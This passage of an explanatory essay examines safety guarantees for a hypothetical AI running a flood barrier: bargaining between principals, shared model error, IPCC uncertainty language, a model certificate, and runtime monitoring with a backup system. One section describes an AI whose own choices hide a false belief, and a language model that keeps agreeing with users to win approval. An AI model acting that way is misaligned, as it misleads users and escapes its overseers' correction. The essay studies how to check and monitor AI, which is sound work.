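In the published reviews of the 2018 paper (NIPS, 2018), one reviewer doubted that people would accept such plans, since they often prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient one that favours somebody else, and may be unable to state their beliefs precisely enough. Another thought the scheme would discourage cheating, because a principal gains from supplying a model that predicts well. Critch is less optimistic and lists honest reporting as an unsolved problem. A principal might misstate its beliefs, or exaggerate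 how well it could do without an agreement, to get a better deal.

The bet may well be unfair to a party that cannot bear to lose. In theory, the utilities account for this, because a town that would be ruined can give ruin an extremely low value. In practice, the town may not know how to put a number on ruin, and the loss may fall on children who never agreed to the bet. A town that trusted a model predicting a slow rise in sea level would also lose influence as the sea rose faster than predicted, just when it most needed the AI's protection.

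Desai and colleagues note that a party that has lost the bet may be tempted to stop cooperating. They calculated what the losing principal expected as each run went on, and found that its expectations fell sharply once the AI turned away from that principal's goal. Critch and Russell likewise expect such bets to help negotiations only if the principals remain willing to honour them afterwards.

Critch accepts that Pareto optimality is not enough. A plan that serves one principal and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal, and a principal who would do better alone has no reason to join. For a safety guarantee, each party should also keep a minimum level of protection whatever the AI observes. The two coastal towns could bet on how to share the income from trade, but not on which of them the AI protects from floods. By the towns' own estimates this gives up some expected benefit, but that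 is reasonable because it keeps the safety of people's homes from depending on whether a forecast is right.

### What evidence can settle

A panel of experts can judge whether the water flows north or south. It can compare both models with measured currents, make the two towns' scientists share their data, and keep both models in the credible set if it cannot tell from the evidence which is right. It can also report that the towns support the AI because they believe opposite models.

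The panel cannot decide how much one town should risk for the other's benefit, or who should pay compensation. The towns have to settle these questions by bargaining or voting, along with the limit on acceptable risk and, because of inductive risk, the standard of evidence. They also need to state what they stand to lose before the panel finishes its work, because the stakes determine which factual disputes matter. For example, if the towns agreed to share all gains and losses equally, each would lose £20 million whichever way the water went. The dispute about currents would no longer affect their decision, and both would vote against the AI.

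This also gives the regulator a simple test for spurious unanimity where the losses are financial. It can ask whether the parties would still agree if they had to share the gains and losses. If they would not, each party agreed because it expected somebody else to bear the harm.

Even honest, unanimous consent is poor evidence of safety. Suppose the AI exposes the town in the water's path to a 6% chance of a £1 billion flood and the other town to none. (The expected damage of £60 million, minus £10 million from trade, is the £50 million loss.) Each town believes the water has only a 15% chance of coming its way, so it puts its own chance of a flood at 0.15 × 6% = 0.9%, within the 1% limit. But under either model one town faces a 6% chance, so a specification that applied the limit to each town would reject the AI even though both towns voted for it.

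## Allowing for shared error and stating the guarantee

A *shared model error* is a mistake or omission common to every model under consideration. Neither averaging models A, B and C nor taking the worst of them accounts for such an error. If no team thought of a ship ramming the closed gates, that risk is missing from both the average of 0.84% and the worst-case bound of 5%. A weighted average never exceeds the highest bound on the list, and because the weights add up to one, they leave no probability for the case where every model is wrong.

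Careful experts with a great deal at stake have made such errors. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

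### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord and colleagues point out that a risk calculation gives the chance of a disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The full chance is

P(flood) = P(sound) × P(flood if sound) + P(flawed) × P(flood if flawed).

For the barrier, the argument is sound if at least one of the three models is right about floods. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all three are wrong, and a 20% chance of a flood in that case. The total is then

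0.95 × 0.84% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 1.80%,

and the AI fails. If the 20% is right, the AI meets the 1% limit only when the chance that all three models are wrong is below about 0.8%. Better proofs would not help much. Even if the verifier proved that floods were impossible under all three models, the second term alone would use up the whole 1%.

Other values give these totals:

| Chance that all three models are wrong | Total if the flood risk is then 5% | Total if it is 20% | Total if it is 100% |
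|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.84% | 0.86% | 0.94% |
| 1% | 0.88% | 1.03% | 1.83% |
| 5% | 1.05% | 1.80% | 5.80% |
| 10% | 1.26% | 2.76% | 10.76% |

The correction matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument, the total risk is about one in a million.

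A flaw might mean that the danger is larger or smaller than calculated. Ord and colleagues argue that larger is more likely when an estimate is extremely low, because almost any other value is higher. This argument works for a one-in-a-billion estimate and fairly well for 0.84%. It is weaker for model C's 5%, because the teams might all have exaggerated the risk. The evaluators would need a positive reason for the 20%, such as how often the estuary flooded before it had a barrier.

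A second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions can cover some of the risk that the first is flawed. This partly answers another objection, that no guarantee could ever be good enough because any argument might be flawed. Ord and colleagues describe a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might create a dangerous black hole. Its first argument was that any such black holes would evaporate. Its second was that black holes that didn't evaporate would probably keep their electric charge, and that charged ones created by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. Its third was that stable, neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. For the barrier, a second argument might be a calculation of how much ice could reach the sea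 in 20 years, based on the fastest glacier flow ever measured rather than on any of the three models.

Ord and colleagues also divide the ways an argument can fail into errors of theory, model and calculation. Calculation errors are common. From studies of hospital drug charts, they estimate that staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of cases. A computer-checked proof removes nearly all calculation errors, which is an advantage of guaranteed safe AI. The remaining risk is almost entirely that the world model, or the science behind it, is wrong.

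### Errors that could occur at any step

The formula that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for model error, (1 − ε)ⁿ, is a special case of this reasoning. It counts any error in the model as a failure, as in the last column of the table. If each step is a week, 20 years contain about 1,000 steps. With a 0.1% chance of error per week, confidence in the guarantee over that period is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 99% confidence, the chance of error would have to be about 0.001% per week.

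The formula works for an error that could start in any week, such as a tide gauge freezing up. It works poorly for errors about the ice, because a model that is wrong about collapsing cliffs is wrong from the first week. Multiplying 1,000 weekly chances would count that one mistake many times. The evaluators would do better to estimate a single chance of shared error for the whole period.

### Model frequencies and real chances

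In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) warn against treating the frequency of an event in a model's runs as its real probability. If an analyst runs a model 1,000 times and sees eight floods, the 0.8% chance of a flood applies in *model-land*, their name for an imaginary world in which simulations are perfect. Taking it as a real probability amounts to an expert judgement that the model's structure has no faults, although the analyst may not have made that judgement consciously. Thompson and Smith call an event that a model cannot produce a "Big Surprise", and report that such events are much too frequent in applied meteorology, geology and economics.

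Running more models does not solve the problem, because an ice sheet can be modeled in unlimited ways and no collection of models is a fair sample of them. By contrast, scientists who are unsure of today's sea level can try every plausible value.

Thompson and Smith suggest asking modellers what they would do with 100 times the resources. A team that would build a better model, rather than refine the probabilities from the present one, already thinks the present model has important faults. The evaluators could ask the teams behind A, B and C this question. Any fault that all three teams name may be a shared error.

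Even a tiny fault in a model can matter. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, imagine a pond whose fish population is a fraction *r* of the most it can hold. A modeller believes that next week's fraction will be 4*r*(1 − *r*). The true rule is slightly different, but from the same starting value the two rules' results after one week never differ by more than 0.005. Frigg and colleagues ran both rules from the same 1,024 starting values. The two sets of forecasts still overlapped fairly well after four weeks, but had almost nothing in common after eight. A small gap doubles in a typical week under this equation, so a gap of 0.005 can grow to more than half the full range in seven weeks.

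Frigg and colleagues call this the *hawkmoth effect*, by analogy with the butterfly effect, in which a small error in the starting conditions grows. Researchers dispute how common it is. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, count at least four publications in which Eric Winsberg, with various co-authors, rejects their argument, and they maintain that his criticisms fail. The critics have a point that one invented pond cannot show how weather or climate models behave. This hardly matters for the barrier, because if all three models are wrong about how ice collapses, the error is large from the start, even without chaos to magnify it.

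### When an AI's own actions hide the error

An AI's actions partly determine which data it gets, so collecting more data may not expose a false model. Suppose the AI believes that closing the gates early in a surge makes them more likely to jam. It therefore always closes them late and never records an early closure. Even if the belief is false, the AI could go 20 years without an observation that contradicts it.

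*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) analyses such cases using the *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, a concept from economics. An AI's set of possible world models is *misspecified* if the truth is not among them. The AI settles on the models that best fit the data its own behaviour produces, then picks the best action under those models. If that is the action it was already taking, the behaviour is in equilibrium and can last indefinitely. *Epistemic Traps* applies this mainly to language models, for example to explain why one that earns approval by agreeing with users may keep agreeing when they are wrong.

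Xu and colleagues propose a test for safety. An analyst starts with all possible actions and removes any that the AI could not justify by a belief learned from the remaining ones. The analyst repeats this until no more actions can be removed. The AI counts as safe if only acceptable actions remain. Xu and colleagues consider this test more concrete than the definition of guaranteed safe AI. But it concerns what an AI may do after much learning, and it gives no limit on the chance of a flood before then.

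The credible-set theorem of Bengio and colleagues gives no protection here, because it requires the true theory to be on the list. The barrier's operators should therefore not rely on the AI's records alone. They could schedule test closures at times the AI would not choose, and use measurements the AI cannot influence, such as readings from offshore gauges and other barriers.

### Estimating the chance of a shared error

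We can't calculate the chance of an error that nobody has thought of, but we can estimate it roughly from how often similar arguments have failed. Ord and colleagues start with scientific papers. Journals retract few of them, but a statistical study of biomedical research suggested that 0.1 to 1% would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. That range is probably a lower limit on the share of papers with serious flaws, because many such flaws never lead to a retraction.

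Counting the steps in an argument also helps to estimate the chance that it contains an error. A safety analysis for the RHIC, an American particle accelerator, used a chain of about 30 steps to put the chance of a certain disaster below two in a billion per year. If each step had a 0.01% chance of being wrong, the chance of an error somewhere in the chain would be about 0.3%, far larger than the estimated chance of disaster. The analysis was flawed because it treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, when nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived. The accelerator ran for five years before anyone corrected this. The corrected estimate was lower than the original, so a flawed argument for safety does not always mean that there is danger.

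For world models, the best evidence is the record of past *error bars*, the ranges that modellers published before they knew the answers. If the ranges were meant to contain the truth 90% of the time, about 10% should have missed. Suppose that models are either sound, in which case they miss 10% of the time, or badly wrong, in which case they always miss. If a share *m* of the ranges missed, the share of badly wrong models is about

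(*m* − 0.1) / 0.9.

For example, if 20 out of 100 ranges missed, the share is about 11%. The record should consist of real forecasts of similar things over similar periods, not fits to past data.

Few fields have enough such forecasts. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of shared error is below 0.8%, the evaluators would need more than 370 comparable and independent cases with no failures. Forty years of readings at the estuary contain only eight separate five-year periods. Even if the models had predicted all eight correctly, the chance of failure could still be as high as 31%. Thompson and Smith distinguish "weather-like" tasks, which forecasters can check repeatedly, from "climate-like" ones, where they have to rely on expert judgement. Predicting how the barrier's gates will perform is closer to a weather-like task, while predicting the ice is a climate-like one.

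The evaluators have to rely on judgement, so they should gather it carefully. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, warn that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from an incomplete understanding of a system, and that groups tend to converge on one view and become too confident in it. They suggest that each member write down an estimate before the discussion starts. The barrier's evaluators could do this for the chance of shared error and publish each person's estimate.

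### How the IPCC allows for model error

The IPCC's 2013 report contains a well-known allowance of this kind. With very high emissions, the middle 90% of the models' results put global warming by the last two decades of the century at 2.6 to 4.8°C, compared with 1986–2005. The IPCC kept those numbers but called the range only "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66%. It made the same change to its sea-level ranges. According to the notes, this was to allow for further uncertainties and different levels of confidence in the models.

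Thompson and Smith read this as about a two-thirds chance that the true value falls inside the range. By the formula above, that implies about a 26% chance that the models are badly wrong. The figure is only illustrative, because "likely" has no upper limit short of certainty. Still, people who had built and run climate models moved as much as a quarter of the probability outside the models' range. It would be surprising if a new model of one estuary needed an allowance for error of less than 1%.

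For sea levels above the likely range, the IPCC gave no probabilities because it judged the evidence insufficient. That is honest, but a specification with a numerical limit requires a number. The barrier's evaluators could give a range for the chance of shared error and show which values lead to a pass.

The IPCC also uses two separate scales. *Likelihood* expresses a probability in words, from "exceptionally unlikely" (at most 1%) to "virtually certain" (at least 99%). *Confidence* has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and depends on the quality and agreement of the evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading confidence as a probability. They also ask authors to describe the evidence and reasoning behind each important finding in a *traceable account*.

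The two scales can appear in one sentence. The IPCC's sixth assessment gives a "very likely" range for climate sensitivity of 2 to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower end and medium confidence in the upper. A reader has to combine a probability for the range with a separate confidence level for each end. According to *Confident, likely, or both*, critics have complained that the fifth assessment applied the system inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remain unclear.

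### What readers make of the words

The psychologist David Budescu and his co-authors tested how the public understands the likelihood terms. More than 11,000 volunteers in 24 countries, using 17 languages, read sentences from an IPCC report and gave the probability they thought each one conveyed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Fordham University reports that most people took "very likely", which the IPCC defines as at least 90%, to mean around 70%. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) describes an earlier test in which the average answer was 62%.

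Readers understood the terms much better when the numbers appeared beside them. Budescu (2016) therefore proposed that the IPCC always print both, and that it let its authors give a narrower range than the standard one, such as "likely (65–75%)", when the evidence allows it.

Words alone would be too coarse for the barrier even if everybody understood them. Floods with a chance of 0.04% and 0.84% are both "exceptionally unlikely", but only the first leaves much room for shared error. The certificate should give numbers for both the chance of a flood and the chance of no flood, since Mastrandrea and colleagues note that people react differently to a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving. It could also express small chances as frequencies, such as one in 500 for 0.2%.

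### A certificate for the barrier

In Dalrymple's plan for the ARIA programme, a certificate is a record detailed enough for a very simple program to check a proof. The people who rely on the barrier need a second document, a *model certificate*, which lists what the proof assumes and who made each judgement. The 20-year guarantee fails under model C, so the model certificate here covers the five-year guarantee, which has a limit of 0.25%.

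| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | The present version of the AI, for five years. A change to its software ends the certificate. |
| Limit | At most a 0.25% chance of a flood (one in 400) |
| Proven bounds | 0.04% under model A, 0.1% under B, 0.2% under C |
| Standard | The AI must pass under every model in the credible set, at the 95% confidence level that the assembly of residents and taxpayers chose before the proofs began. |
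| Weights | 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.1 for C. The evaluators calculated them from equal priors and published observations. The average bound is 0.08%, for information only. |
| Excluded models | Model D, which adds an ice-sheet collapse in year ten to model A. The evaluators found no physical mechanism for it. Its five-year bound would be the same as A's. |
| Known gaps | Ship collisions and sabotage. Only the allowance below covers them. |
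| Allowance for shared error | A 2% chance that all three models are wrong, with a 2.5% chance of a flood in that case. The evaluators judged these figures; nobody has proved them. |
| Total | 0.98 × 0.2% + 0.02 × 2.5% ≈ 0.246% |
| Dissent | One of the seven evaluators puts the chance of shared error at 5%. The total would then be 0.315%, and the AI would fail. |
| Void if | The gates fail to close twice, the sea rises more than 6 centimetres, or scientists find a mechanism that could raise the highest bound above its present value. |

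The total uses the highest of the three bounds, so it does not depend on the weights, but it does depend heavily on the allowance. The pass is so narrow that a regulator could reasonably refuse it, and the entry on dissent gives a specific reason to refuse. A certificate based on the same proofs but stating only "at most 0.2%" would have hidden this.

The certificate needs an entry for each excluded model because an exclusion can matter later. Excluding Model D makes no difference in the first five years, but after one renewal the collapse it predicts would be imminent. Residents who read the certificate would know to question the exclusion then.

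The evaluators should set the allowance before they see the bounds, as they do with the standard of evidence. Otherwise a developer who narrowly misses the limit could press them to lower the allowance from 2% to 1%, and no observation would show that they were wrong to agree.

### Checking assumptions while the AI runs

The 2.5% in the allowance depends on monitoring. If the chance of a flood under a shared error is 20% over 20 years, it might be about 5% over five years. The evaluators halved the 5% because they expected monitoring to give the operators enough warning to prevent the flood in half of these cases. Without the halving, the total would be 0.296% and the AI would fail, so the certificate is valid only while the monitoring works.

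Dalrymple proposes monitoring especially the propositions that the safety proof relies on. This makes the task manageable, because a model of the estuary may contain thousands of assumptions but the proof might use only a few dozen, such as the assumption that the gates fail to close no more than once in 500 attempts.

Suppose the gates close 30 times a year, or 150 times in five years. If they fail one time in 500, as assumed, the chance of two or more failures in those five years is less than 4%. If they fail one time in 50, the chance is about 80%. Voiding the certificate at the second failure therefore rarely causes a false alarm and usually detects a failure rate ten times worse than assumed. But it would still miss that rate about one time in five, and either failure could happen during a storm.

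When a check fails, the backup takes over. Dalrymple expects it to perform worse than the AI but to have stronger guarantees across a wider range of situations. The barrier's backup might close the gates at every fairly high tide, which would delay many ships but would not depend on accurate surge forecasts. The backup's own bounds would have to allow for the extra wear on the gates.

The evaluators should count monitoring as reducing the risk only when the warning would come early enough to act on. It would probably come too late for a collision or a sudden collapse of the ice.

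### Planned revision

London already manages its flood defences by scheduled revision. The Environment Agency published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012 to protect the city and the estuary to the end of the century. The planners set out several sequences of measures, which include improving the Thames Barrier or building a new one, and left the choice until later rather than commit to a single forecast of sea-level rise. The agency monitors ten indicators, including the sea level, the state of the defences and how often the barrier closes. It reviews the plan every five years and updates it fully about every ten.

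The first full update, in 2023, brought the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier forward from 2065 to 2050. It also called for a decision on the barrier's long-term future by 2040, so that the chosen option can be ready by 2070. The planners worked backwards from how long construction takes instead of waiting until the water was almost too high.

The evaluators can set the limits in the certificate in the same way. Suppose the proofs hold as long as the sea rises by no more than 10 centimetres, extra defences take two years to build, and the sea could rise by 2 centimetres a year. The certificate should then lapse at 6 centimetres, because waiting longer to start building could leave the town without a valid guarantee until the defences are ready.

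The AI will be revised more often than the walls. A developer may want to update the software every few months, and each update needs new proofs. Dalrymple's plan includes version control for world models, which would record every change, as it does for code. The verifier could then repeat only the proofs that a change affects, and residents could see whether someone had relaxed an assumption. If the sea approached the 6-centimetre limit, the easiest response would be to raise the limit to 8. The regulator should therefore require the developer to publish any change to the void conditions, along with the reasons, before it takes effect.
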